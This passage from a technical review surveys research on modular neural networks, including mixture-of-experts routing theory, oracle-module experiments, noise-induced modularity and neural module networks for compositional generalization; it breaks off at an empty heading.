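In a dense network, the pattern that links feature inputs to feature outputs also includes the identity inputs and outputs because they all correlate, so the network learns these links together. Jarvis and colleagues prove that a dense network never learns a fully systematic solution, in which feature outputs depend only on feature inputs, for any dataset in their family. Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden layers does not produce a systematic solution if the feature module still receives the identity inputs. Only complete separation produces one, and grouping even a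 few identity components with the features prevents it.

This standard is strict, since any leak counts as failure. Suppose a dense network trains on four of the eight objects, chosen so that the three features are uncorrelated, with identity codes of size 1. At the least-squares solution, the feature inputs supply four-fifths of each feature output and the identity inputs supply one-fifth. A new object's identity input contributes nothing, so the feature outputs have the right sign but only 80% of the right size. With identity codes of size 2, the outputs are only 50% of the right size. The theorem rules out an exact solution, but a classifier that only needs the right sign might still get every answer right.

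The leak did matter in a nonlinear test. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side and trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, to output each digit and a separate label for the whole number, from 0 to 999. One network shared all its convolutional layers between the two kinds of label. The other had two parallel streams, each with half as many filters. The split network's digit outputs reached almost zero test error, while the shared network's generalized much worse. Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the difference, since the split network had no extra filters. Both streams received the whole image, so the split divided only the outputs. That may have been enough because the images contained no separate identity code.

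Natural data rarely allow such a clean separation. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognize the colour red. If many of the red objects in its training images carry a Ferrari logo, the module may learn to detect the logo instead, which will not help it recognize a red ball.

Modules can also save data by sharing a layer. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse deep linear networks with gates that switch parts on and off. One of their networks has seven input modules, seven output modules and a shared middle layer. Each input module was trained with only four of the output modules, yet the network also performed perfectly on the 21 pairings it had never seen. The middle layer takes part in all 28 trained pairings and each outer module in only four, so the middle layer learns faster, and inputs from different modules come to have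 the same internal representation. However, the result depends heavily on the network's design, in which every pairing performs the same underlying task and the designer sets the gates so that only the right modules are active for each input.

### Routers that find clusters

A mixture of experts has to learn for itself which expert should handle each input. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can do so on one kind of clustered data. Each input is a set of patches in random order. For an input from cluster 1, one patch contains the label signal, which is +v₁ or −v₁ depending on the correct label. Another contains the centre signal c₁, which identifies the cluster. A third contains another cluster's label signal with a random sign, which acts as a decoy. The remaining patches are noise.

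Chen and colleagues prove that no single expert can get more than 87.5% of such inputs right if the decoys are as strong as the real signals. Each expert applies the same function f to every patch and adds up the results, and the limit follows from that sum. With two clusters and no noise, for example:

- An input from cluster 1 with a positive label and a negative decoy gives f(v₁) + f(c₁) + f(−v₂), which should be positive.
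- An input from cluster 2 with a negative label and a positive decoy gives f(−v₂) + f(c₂) + f(v₁), which should be negative.

The two sums differ only in the centre signal, so f(c₁) must be larger than f(c₂). Reversing all the signs gives another pair of inputs, for which f(c₁) must be smaller than f(c₂). These conditions contradict each other, so at least one of the four inputs is misclassified. The eight combinations of cluster, label and decoy sign are equally likely, so the error is at least 1/8.

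The single expert fails because its design keeps the patches separate, the same additive restriction that prevented the split layer in the opening example from computing a product. The router adds the missing interaction by using the centre signal to select the expert that processes the rest. The theorem doesn't show that a mixture of experts beats dense networks in general, since a dense network that receives all the patches together can represent the solution.

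Gradient descent can find this arrangement. At the start of training, the router distributes inputs almost at random, and each expert's random weights line up slightly better with one cluster's label signal than with the others. The experts use a cubic function, z³, whose slope grows with the square of z, so an alignment of 0.2 grows roughly four times as fast as one of 0.1. The initial differences widen until each expert is good at one cluster, and the router only then learns to send it that cluster's inputs. Linear experts lack this amplification. A mixture of linear experts could represent a perfect solution to this task, but it did not find one in training.

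In a test with four clusters and decoys as strong as the signals, a single nonlinear network scored 73%, a mixture of eight linear experts 96% and a mixture of eight nonlinear experts 99.99%. All three had 128 filters. Giving the single network 512 filters lowered its score to 68%, so small size does not explain why it trailed the mixtures.

The proof also depends on two measures against collapse. Chen and colleagues add random noise to the router's choices to make it explore, and they rescale each expert's gradient so that experts with more inputs don't improve faster. Some experts can still go unused. In one run with perfect accuracy, four of the eight experts handled one cluster each and the other four received no inputs, so idle experts are not always a sign of failure.

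On real photographs, the benefit of using a mixture of experts depended on the task. Chen and colleagues compared single networks with mixtures of four experts of the same design, so the mixtures had more parameters. In ordinary classification of CIFAR-10 images, a single ResNet18, a common image network, scored 95.5% and the mixture scored 95.3%. In detecting whether an image had been rotated by 30 degrees, the single network scored 88.2% and the mixture scored 92.6%. The researchers designed the rotation task so that images would cluster by kind of object, which was unrelated to whether they had been rotated. The extra parameters may have contributed to the gain, although they did not improve accuracy in ordinary classification.

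A later paper, *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025), uses a more ordinary baseline, a standard network trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small samples of the data). In a regression task where each cluster has its own simple function, it proves that this network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of experts succeeds. The explanation depends on the information exponent, which measures how faint the first useful learning signal is. For example, if one cluster's target is z + z² and another's is −z + z², each has a linear part that is easy to learn, but in the pooled data the linear parts cancel and only the fainter quadratic signal remains. This resembles the interference between two tasks that share a weight, and here routing helps with optimization as well as with the amount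 of data.

### The cost of choosing experts

Routing also gives a network more ways to fit noise, because the choice of experts is itself something to learn. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proposes an upper bound for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is at most

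N^(−2β/d) + N/n + L·ℓ·k·log(eM/k)/n

N is the number of active parameters, n is the number of training examples, d is the effective dimension of the data and β is the smoothness of the target. L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the input in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the router picks k of M experts for each token. The first term is the error that remains because the network is too small to represent the target, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the error from estimating the active parameters with limited data, and the third is the error added by routing.

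The logarithm comes from counting the ways to choose k experts from M. There are at most (eM/k)^k, and the logarithm of that number is k log(eM/k). The router makes one such choice for every token in every layer, which gives the factors L and ℓ. With two active experts, k log(eM/k) is 4.8 for a pool of eight and 8.9 for a pool of 64, so increasing the pool eightfold less than doubles the routing term.

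The bound assumes that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, that the parameters have a fixed maximum size and that training finds the best fit to the data. It is also only an upper bound, so without a matching lower bound it can't show that the loss of real models grows with the routing term. Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own experiments suggest that it often doesn't. The loss rose with the routing term when M/k was at most 8. But with four active experts, enlarging the pool from 16 to 64 reduced the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the routing term grew by more than half. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the improvement to specialization, which the theory doesn't include.

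The bound may also not cover everything a mixture has to learn. It counts only active parameters, but training has to set the parameters of all the experts. Suppose that inputs fall into 1,000 clusters, each with its own expert and its own unrelated answer. A hundred examples can reveal at most a hundred of the answers. But the formula suggests that learning should be easy, because only one expert is active at a time and log(1,000e) is only about 7.9. The proof treats one routing pattern at a time, and it is hard to see how that accounts for a model that uses different experts on different inputs. Direct scaling measurements on language models are better evidence about the drawbacks of a large pool of experts.

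### Recovering modules from examples

*Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug et al., 2024) examines when a network can learn, from examples alone, the modules that make up a task. A "teacher" network with known modules generates data for many tasks, each combining the modules differently, and a "student" network learns from that data.

They use hypernetworks, in which one network generates the weights of another. Pfeiffer and colleagues explain that the weights of a simple hypernetwork amount to a stack of modules, and the code for each task acts as a set of routing scores. With two modules Θ₁ and Θ₂, a task might have the code (z₁, z₂) and use the weights z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂.

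Schug and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the examples determine the modules up to a linear transformation, and the student does not have to see an exponential number of module combinations. Ten modules that can each be on or off, for example, have 1,023 combinations with at least one module on. In their experiments, networks trained across many tasks could discover modules that generalized to new combinations when the conditions held.

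The qualification "up to a linear transformation" means that a student can generalize exactly as well as the teacher without learning any of the teacher's modules. For example, a student that has learned Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂ can reproduce every task by weighting them by (z₁ + z₂)/2 and (z₁ − z₂)/2, respectively. Success on new combinations is therefore weak evidence that a network's modules match the categories a person would use.

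Other results on hypernetworks concern what a network can represent. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) shows that the network that does the main task can be much smaller when a hypernetwork generates its weights than in the usual design, where the task code is just another input. The theory doesn't establish that gradient descent finds such a solution, but experiments suggest that it does.

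*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) proposes a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteed success on new combinations. The network's structure must match the steps of the task, and each intermediate result must keep all the information that later steps need and nothing more. The proof has passed the proof checker Lean. The argument that the condition is necessary also assumes that no guarantee is possible unless each component has received, during training, every input it will receive in the test.

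Li's example shows that a network whose structure matches the task can still fail to generalize. The network must decide whether an odd number of three bits are 1. It first combines bits one and two into an intermediate value, then combines that value with bit three. Training covers every input except 100 and 110. The first step should output "odd" for both 10 and 01. If it gives them the same output, the network will get 100 right, because the second step was trained on that output followed by 0 in the input 010. If it gives them different outputs, the network can still fit all six training examples, but the second step was never trained on the output for 10 followed by 0, so its answer for 100 could be anything.

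Li's remedy is to compress the intermediate values during training and to design the structure from prior knowledge of the task. That knowledge is easy to get for three bits, but for photographs and text there is usually no agreed list of parts. A sentence can be divided by word, grammatical role or topic, and each division may suit a different question about it. None of these proofs shows which division to build into a language model, or whether any fixed division would fit the data well enough to be worth using. Even when researchers know the parts and give a network room for them, end-to-end training often fails to assign the parts to separate modules.

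## Experiments on artificial tasks whose parts are known

Artificial tasks also let researchers check whether each module of a trained network handles one of the task's true parts, and whether the network performs better as a result. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal and colleagues set the framework for this work by measuring how much correct modules improve performance and how much of that improvement ordinary training achieves.

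### Correct modules and learned modules

In their simplest task, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The answer is

y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

Each rule has its own random coefficients. If rule 1 has coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3, the inputs (1, 2) give 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. The network predicts y in the regression version and only the sign of y in the classification version.

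Mittal and colleagues also wrote tasks for attention layers and recurrent networks. Attention layers let a network look up relevant items elsewhere in a sequence, so each rule in those tasks specifies which items to look up and how to combine them. In the tasks for recurrent networks, each rule updates a running state in a different way, and the rule can change at every step.

They compared four models with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

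- The monolithic network receives the numbers and the label and has no modules.
- The modular network has one module per rule. Each module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the network averages the answers in proportion to the scores.
- The network with rule-only routing is the same, except that it computes the scores from the label alone, so x₁ and x₂ can't influence the choice of module.
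- The oracle always uses module 1 for rule 1, module 2 for rule 2, and so on.

They measured collapse and specialization separately. One collapse score is 1 − R·p, where p is the least-used module's share of the activity. One score for missing specialization is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, meaning how much the rule reveals about which module is active. In both cases 0 is best and 1 is worst. With four rules and four modules, for example, the scores come out like this:

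| Behaviour of the router | Collapse | Missing specialization |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules equally active on every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules take one rule each, one takes two rules, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

So a network with an idle module can be more specialized than one that spreads its work evenly.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules and five network sizes. For each task and size they averaged five training runs and recorded which model did best on data like the training data. That makes 1,000 comparisons. The oracle won 614 of them, the network with rule-only routing 205, the monolithic network 108 and the ordinary modular network 73. When only the ordinary modular network and the monolithic network competed, the modular one won 596 times. The results varied a good deal from task to task:

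| Task | Oracle was the best of the four | Ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, classification | 76.0% | 89.6% |
| Two numbers, regression | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| Attention, classification | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Attention, regression | 42.8% | 51.6% |
| Recurrent, classification | 64.8% | 54.4% |
| Recurrent, regression | 77.6% | 13.6% |

The modular network usually beat the monolithic one but came first overall less often, because where learned modules did well, the oracle usually did better still. These figures also ignore the size of each win, and Mittal and colleagues report that the modular network's lead over the monolithic one was often small. On the recurrent regression task, in the last row, the monolithic network beat the modular one in 86% of comparisons, yet the oracle was still the best model most of the time. A modular solution therefore suited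 the task, but training failed to find it.

The oracle's advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few, the monolithic network often did as well as the modular models or better. With learned routing, both collapse and specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. Part of the problem was that the router could attend to x₁ and x₂, which are irrelevant to the choice of rule. But hiding them improved specialization only marginally, and the network with rule-only routing still fell well short of the oracle.

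Poor routing probably does so much harm because the modules are small. Every module also receives the rule label and could in principle handle several rules, but with equal total parameters, each of 32 modules has roughly a thirty-second of the capacity. A module that ends up with five rules is a very small monolithic network, while the capacity of idle modules is wasted. This is an inference from the design, but it fits the finding that the problem grows with the number of rules.

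Every training step used new examples, about 25.6 million in all for the two-number tasks, and the answers contained no noise. Overfitting therefore played no part, and neither did reduced variance, the main statistical argument for a well-chosen constraint. The oracle's gains must have come from easier optimization or from better use of a limited number of parameters, and it did learn faster as well as perform better at the end of training. Correct modules might help more with scarce data than these experiments suggest.

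The gap between the oracle and the learned modules may also be larger than necessary. Mittal and colleagues did not tune their generic training settings for each model, and they did not use load balancing, though they suggest it as a possible remedy. They also used only soft routing, so every module ran on every input.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a remedy of this kind that adds two training objectives. One concentrates each input on a few modules, and the other encourages different inputs to use different modules. Together they encourage high mutual information between inputs and modules, a quantity similar to the one in the specialization score above. The modules came to respond to particular classes of input with little loss of accuracy relative to the baseline, but this doesn't show that the specialization is useful. A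 module that responds to one class of input also doesn't necessarily correspond to a real part of the task.

### Building in more of the answer

If training can't be relied on to find a task's parts, a designer can supply them, but how much does the designer have to know? Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, compared networks on tasks with a simple, known structure. The networks ranged from dense ones, with no assumptions about the task built in, to hierarchical ones with sparse wiring and separate modules, which reuse the same module for the same job in several places.

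Each task is made up of a hierarchy of smaller functions. According to *Neural Sculpting* (2023), each of these functions has its own distinct set of inputs, and functions higher in the hierarchy reuse its output. For example, a network can use seven steps to decide whether an odd number of eight bits are 1. Each step takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Someone who didn't know this structure would have to learn the answers for all 256 possible inputs. If they knew how the steps were connected, they would have to learn seven small functions with four possible inputs each, or 28 cases in total. If they also knew that all seven steps were the same, they would have to learn only four cases.

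Reusing one module also gives it more training. Each example passes through the shared module seven times, so 1,000 examples give it 7,000 uses, while seven separate modules would get 1,000 uses each. The benefit is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, because the network isn't given the correct intermediate values and has to infer them from the final answer.

Patil and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. Reusing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and generalization, and it helped when data were scarce, which they attribute to better specialization and less redundancy. Their result complements the unlimited-data experiments, which couldn't show a benefit from reuse when data are scarce. But to reuse modules, a designer needs to know which parts of a problem are the same as well as where the parts are. Even that knowledge may be hard to use, since Boopathy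 and colleagues observed that it remained unclear how to exploit a task's modularity while training a network.

Some knowledge of a task's structure can come from a trained network. The method in *Neural Sculpting* repeatedly removes units and connections from a deep network during training, then looks for modules in what remains. It recovered the hierarchy of a wide range of logical functions and of two tasks with handwritten digits. This is encouraging, but a designer who has to train a large network to discover the structure has already done much of the training that knowing the structure was supposed to make unnecessary.

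### Separate wiring without separate work

In the two-halves experiment, Béna and Goodman wired the network with the correct split but let training determine what each half did. The network must report one of its two handwritten digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise, so each half needs to send only a single bit.

Training a small classifier to name each digit from the activity of one half of the frozen network doesn't reliably show whether that half has specialized. The activity of 100 units retains so much of the original image that the classifier does very well even when the half's internal weights are random. Béna and Goodman therefore passed the activity through a bottleneck of five neurons, which is enough to identify a digit but not to carry much of the image. They also searched for the 5% of weights that best recognized each digit and counted how many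 were in the matching half. On that measure, specialization began to increase substantially at a Q of about 0.4, a lower Q than on their other two measures.

The two halves of a network can still communicate a lot at a Q of 0.4. In their later experiments, Béna and Goodman used halves of 25 units, which allow 625 links in each direction. About 69 of those links remain at a Q of 0.4, while the task requires the halves to share only one bit. The training objective doesn't discourage them from sharing more, and they specialized only weakly even when Q was above 0.4.

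The later experiments also show which other conditions matter:

- With separate inputs, specialization depended mainly on the number of links between the halves.
- When both halves saw both digits, it depended on their size. They divided the work only when each was too small to recognize two digits by itself.
- When the two digits were strongly correlated, the halves did not specialize, because knowing one digit already revealed a lot about the other.
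- When the halves received letters from two different sets, specialization was stronger, since learning to read one set is less useful for reading the other.

How the answers were combined also mattered. In one design, each half produced an answer, and the network used the one with higher confidence. In these networks, one half often produced most of the final answers, so it needed information about both digits, and the other half passed information to it. This is a different division of labour from the one the task was designed to have. Béna and Goodman concede that it is arguably a form of specialization, though their measures don't detect it.

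Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single example. Specialization dropped immediately when the halves communicated over many links. When one digit appeared before the other, both halves began to specialize in the visible digit. A module's specialization score can therefore depend on when the researcher measures it.

Béna and Goodman studied what makes modules specialize. Small halves and few links produced specialization, but accuracy increased with the number of links, so the most specialized networks were not the most accurate. These results are not an argument for scarcity, and they give no reason to think that specialization improved performance.

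### Noise that favours separate channels

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes an attempt to make training find the correct modules without specifying them. The main task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different random function of one input. A fully connected network can solve this with four separate channels, or it can mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later. There are vastly more mixed solutions than separate ones, and ordinary training produces a mixed one.

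They then added random noise to the activity h of each hidden unit during training, with variance proportional to |h|^α. Noise of constant size (α = 0) did not make the network more modular. Four channels formed when the noise grew with activity, whether its variance was proportional to the activity, like the Poisson noise of real neurons (α = 1), or its standard deviation was (α = 2).

A small example shows why the scaling matters. Suppose a linear network copies two inputs to two outputs, and the current input is (1, 0). A modular network has one hidden unit for each input, with activities of 1 and 0. A mixed network might instead have hidden units that compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, each with an activity of about 0.71, and recombine them at the output. Constant noise causes the same total error in both networks. With Poisson noise, the error is proportional to the total activity,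 which is 1 in the modular network and 1.41 in the mixed one, so training favors separation. With α = 2, the error depends on the total squared activity, which is 1 in both networks. Qian and colleagues found that with this kind of noise, a linear network stayed mixed, but channels emerged when the units were nonlinear.

The noise can be replaced by a penalty that estimates the error it would have caused:

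penalty = Σ w²·|h|^α

The sum runs over all connections, where w is the weight of the connection and h is the activity of the unit that sends the signal. The penalty on a connection is large only if the connection is strong and its sender is active. When α = 0, activity has no effect and the formula becomes the ordinary penalty on squared weights, which did not produce modules. Dropout did produce them, because switching off a unit at random is a form of noise that grows with the unit's activity. These results support the forum proposal's claim that dropout makes networks modular, but not its claim that ordinary weight penalties do.

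The penalty also worked on some entangled tasks. In one version, the correct curves applied to combinations of the second and third inputs. The network combined those two inputs in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When the task instead combined two of the outputs, the network left the mixing until its last layer.

The main drawback is the amount of data required. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. Qian and colleagues estimate that, for D inputs, the number of examples required grows roughly as D·m^D, where m is the number needed along one dimension. If m is 5, this gives 50 for two inputs, 2,500 for four and about 3 million for eight. Their experiments also showed exponential growth. A learner given the correct pairing of inputs and outputs would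 need only about as many examples as learning a single curve takes. The penalty can therefore select a modular solution, but it doesn't provide the saving in data that makes modular solutions attractive.

Once the modules had formed, they made the network more robust. When Qian and colleagues added noise during testing, networks trained with the new penalty had lower error than networks trained with an ordinary weight penalty, provided there were enough training data. This advantage appeared at the same amount of data as the modules did, which is more interesting than the advantage itself, since a penalty on sensitivity to noise is expected to reduce it.

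Their most striking results on generalization come from a different experiment, with networks that were modular from the start and had neither the noise nor the new penalty. The target was a bell-shaped function of two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)]

The networks trained only on points inside a circle where both inputs had the same sign, and were tested on points where the signs differed. The modular network processed each input separately before combining the results, which suits a function of x₁² + x₂². Its error was almost as low where the signs differed as where they matched. A fully connected network did much worse where the signs differed, as did a network with the same narrow shape as the modular one but a first layer that mixed the inputs. The pattern was the same for functions built from random waves.

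In about two or three of 20 runs, the modular network learned the wrong function despite having the correct architecture, because it found another solution that fitted the training data equally well. A simple version of this solution gives each square the sign of its input, adds the two and ignores the sign of the total. For (0.5, 0.5), the total is correctly 0.5. For (0.5, −0.5), the signed squares cancel, so the network outputs 1 when the right answer is 0.37. Qian and colleagues left out the five highest and five lowest errors when they averaged over 20 runs, so their averages describe a typical run and exclude these failures.

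Qian and colleagues also checked whether built-in modules learn their intended functions when fully connected layers follow. If the modules had only one layer, the later layers took over some of the computation. With two or more layers, the modules learned the separate curves, however many fully connected layers followed. Modules evidently need enough capacity for their part of the task. This is almost the opposite of Béna and Goodman's result, in which scarce resources made the halves specialize. The difference is probably due to the wiring, since Qian and colleagues' modules could not exchange information until they had finished computing.

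### How far the results extend

In every one of these studies that tested it, networks did better when their modules matched the task. The studies also agree that such a match is hard to get by training alone. The router may settle on a poor division, the links between modules may carry too much information, or there may be too little data to reveal the structure. But all of the studies used tasks that favour modules in ways natural data may not.

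Most importantly, separating the parts of these tasks had little downside. In Mittal and colleagues' tasks, the coefficients of each rule are random and independent, so practice on one rule gives no information about another. Qian and colleagues' four curves are also independent. Separation therefore eliminates interference without losing any transfer of knowledge about the rules themselves. Languages, by contrast, share vocabulary and grammar, so a module trained only on Spanish would miss what it could have learned from Italian.

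Natural data may also have no single correct division for an oracle to use. For example, Mittal and colleagues note that the modules of a model trained on many languages could correspond to individual languages or to language families. They suggest building a separate oracle for each plausible division and seeing which performs best. That would show whether a division is useful, but it wouldn't rule out a better one that nobody had considered.

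The tests of generalization were also limited. Mittal and colleagues tried inputs with a wider spread than in training and, where the task allowed, sequences of different lengths. They did not test the networks on arrangements of rules withheld from training, where advocates of modularity expect it to help most. On the shifted data they did test, learned modules outperformed the monolithic network in every comparison on the two-number regression task, but in only 5.6% of comparisons on the recurrent one. The researchers note that performance on such data often closely followed performance on ordinary data.

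## Tests on new combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalization is the benefit that researchers most often claim for modules. To test it, they leave some combinations out of the training data but include every part. For example, the training images might include red cubes, red spheres and blue cubes but no blue spheres. A network that has learned colour and shape separately should recognize a blue sphere, whereas one that has learned blue only as a property of cubes may not. The network also has to do well on new images of the familiar combinations, because otherwise a failure on blue spheres could just mean that it is a poor classifier.

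Some combinations also require the parts to interact. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of generating a picture of a peacock eating rice after training on peacocks and rice only in separate pictures. A picture of a chicken eating rice would help, because it shows how a beak and rice interact. They argue that a model can generate a new combination if each such interaction occurred somewhere in training. That is more likely when each part of the scene depends directly on only a few others.

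### Networks assembled to fit a question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, designed a system that answers questions about images by assembling a different network for each question from a stock of small modules. A standard grammar parser analyses the question, and the result determines the layout, meaning which modules to use and how to connect them. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the network works like this:

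1. Two modules each produce a heat map of the image, one marking red regions and the other marking circles.
2. A module for "above" shifts the circle map upwards, so that it marks the regions above circles.
3. Another module keeps only the regions marked on both the shifted map and the red map.
4. A final module checks whether anything is left and answers yes or no.

All the modules train together on the final answers, and each one learns its function from the questions in which it appears, rather than having it programmed. The labels "red" and "above" only determine where the system uses a module.

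Andreas and colleagues tested the system on 244 yes-or-no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes. It got 90.6% right, while a standard network that took the question and image as input got 65.3%, barely better than always giving the more common answer (63.0%). They then trained the system without the most complex questions, which needed six modules. It still got 89.7% of those right, so it could handle longer combinations than it had seen. However, the parser gave the system a large advantage, because the standard network had to infer the structure of each question without one.

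The results on real photographs were much weaker. The modules alone answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for a network that read only the question. Combining the modules with a question-reading network raised the score to 54.8%, about one point above the previous best. Many of these questions involved little composition, which limited how much the modules could help.

The parser was another weakness. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that it often failed on longer questions and then used a default layout that ignored their structure. *Learning to Reason* (2017) therefore replaced the parser with a network that learns to predict the layout.

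### Trees and chains

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested how much the layout matters and whether a network can learn it. In their task, SQOOP, the network gets a small image with five letters or digits scattered over it and has to answer a question such as whether there is an A to the left of a B. Both characters are always present, along with decoys, so the network has to compare positions. With 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below), there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, each first character appears with only one second character, or partner, during training. That leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. Easier versions have 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. The harder versions have less varied training questions, but every version has about a million training examples.

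The modular networks all used three modules of the same design, one for each character and one for the relation. In the tree layout, both character modules received the image and passed their outputs to the relation module. In the chain layout, the first character's module received the image, the second's received only the first module's output, and the relation module came last.

The tree solved even the hardest version almost perfectly. The chain learned the task easily when training included every pair, but it did barely better than guessing on the hardest version and failed badly even with 18 partners. When Bahdanau and colleagues also fed the image to every module in the chain, it did about as well as general-purpose networks. Two of those networks, FiLM and MAC, had error rates below 1% when training included every pair, but their error rates on the hardest version were 35% and 14%.

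Modules with the wrong layout were therefore worse than no modules, probably because the chain's second module receives only the first module's output. What it learns about B can then depend on B having followed A. In the tree, the module for B receives the image directly and works the same way whatever the other character is.

Bahdanau and colleagues had to know the right layout to build the tree. In another experiment, they let training adjust the probability of using the tree instead of the chain, and the network averaged the answers from both, weighted by their probabilities. They tried two module designs, one with separate weights for each word and one with shared weights that each word rescales.

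| Module design | Starting probability of tree | Error with 1 partner | Final probability of tree | Error with 18 partners | Final probability of tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 0.1 | 31.9% | 0.08 | 4.0% | 0.59 |
| Separate weights | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Separate weights | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Shared weights | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.02 |
| Shared weights | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
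| Shared weights | 0.9 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

When the tree layout started with a probability of 0.1, training never found it on the hardest version, where the network most needed it. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even 0.1 is generous, because a more complicated problem would have far more than two possible layouts. A chain can also fit the training questions, so the network can reach a low training loss without the tree.

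They also fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to respond to. The average error on the hardest version was 27%, but with two partners per character, nine of ten runs were almost perfect, and with 18 partners all ten were. A little more variety in the training questions did much to compensate for not specifying each module's words in advance.

### How finely to divide the work

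Even with the right layout, a designer has to decide how much each module should cover. A network could have one module for all visual properties, a module each for colour and size, or a separate module for every individual colour and size. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared these options on handwritten digits that varied in category, colour, size and lighting. The digits had 21 attribute values in 450 possible combinations, only some of which were included in training.

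The intermediate division, with one module for each group of related properties, did best on new combinations. A single shared module did worst, and the gaps between designs reached about 15 percentage points. Extra parameters can't fully explain these gaps, because the finest division had the most modules and still did worse than the intermediate one. Splitting the image encoder, the first stage of the network, helped more than splitting the later stages.

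All the designs got close to 100% on familiar combinations, so an ordinary test would not have shown these differences. On two of the tasks, D'Amario and colleagues also trained on ten times as many examples of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations did not improve, so the finer modules had not simply received too few examples.

They then applied the idea to CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. They took an existing neural module network and replaced its single image encoder with one for each group of subtasks:

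| Accuracy | One encoder | One encoder per group |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| New combinations | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| New combinations: naming a shape | 40% | 52% |
| New combinations: naming a colour | 60% | 67% |
| New combinations: whether two shapes match | 89% | 79% |

The division improved accuracy on new combinations by about four points and reduced it on familiar ones by nearly as much. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often new combinations come up. The network also had the considerable help of receiving the correct layout for every question.

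### Learning the parts separately

If a task has known parts, an engineer can also train a module for each part separately and join the modules afterwards. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019), in *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, tried this with a network that sorts lists of digits. At each step, a control module chooses one of five operations, such as moving a pointer, swapping two digits or stopping.

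One experiment compared two networks with the same modules, which were trained separately in the "modular" network and together in the "monolithic" one. The experiment therefore tests separate training and provides little evidence about modular architecture. A standard recurrent network without these modules did not learn to sort.

Training the modules separately was faster by orders of magnitude, even when Castillo-Bolado and colleagues trained them one after another. But the jointly trained network did better on lists longer than those in training, and its accuracy declined more slowly as the lists grew. They suggest this may be because the separate modules received a weaker training signal and had to meet stricter requirements, including coping with noisy inputs. To compensate for the weaker signal, they repeated the separate training with a learning rate five times higher. This cut the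 training time by more than half but improved generalization only slightly.

Accumulated errors may also have contributed. The sorting method compares every pair of digits, which takes 21 comparisons for seven digits and 91 for fourteen. If each comparison succeeded 99% of the time, the network would sort 81% of the shorter lists correctly but only 40% of the longer ones. Joint training penalizes this accumulation, while separate training mostly penalizes errors within each operation.

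*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drawback to isolated practice in language models. The researchers taught a model 24 operations for transforming a string of text and tested it on new chains of them. The "modules" in the title are reusable reasoning steps, which the model learned without a separate part of the network for each one. The model trained first on worked examples with three operations each, then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on new chains of four from 4.8% to 14.8%, while reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%.

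This difference may arise partly because a chain of three resembles a chain of four more closely than a single operation does. But training on chains also taught the parts. After reinforcement learning on only chains of three, a model was 43.7 points more accurate on single operations. Kong and colleagues also removed eight operations from the reinforcement learning data. Training that added them back in isolation did not generalize well to longer chains, but training that added chains containing them did. Knowing the parts evidently doesn't guarantee knowing how to combine them, so training modules separately can leave out that important skill.

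### How many experts to activate

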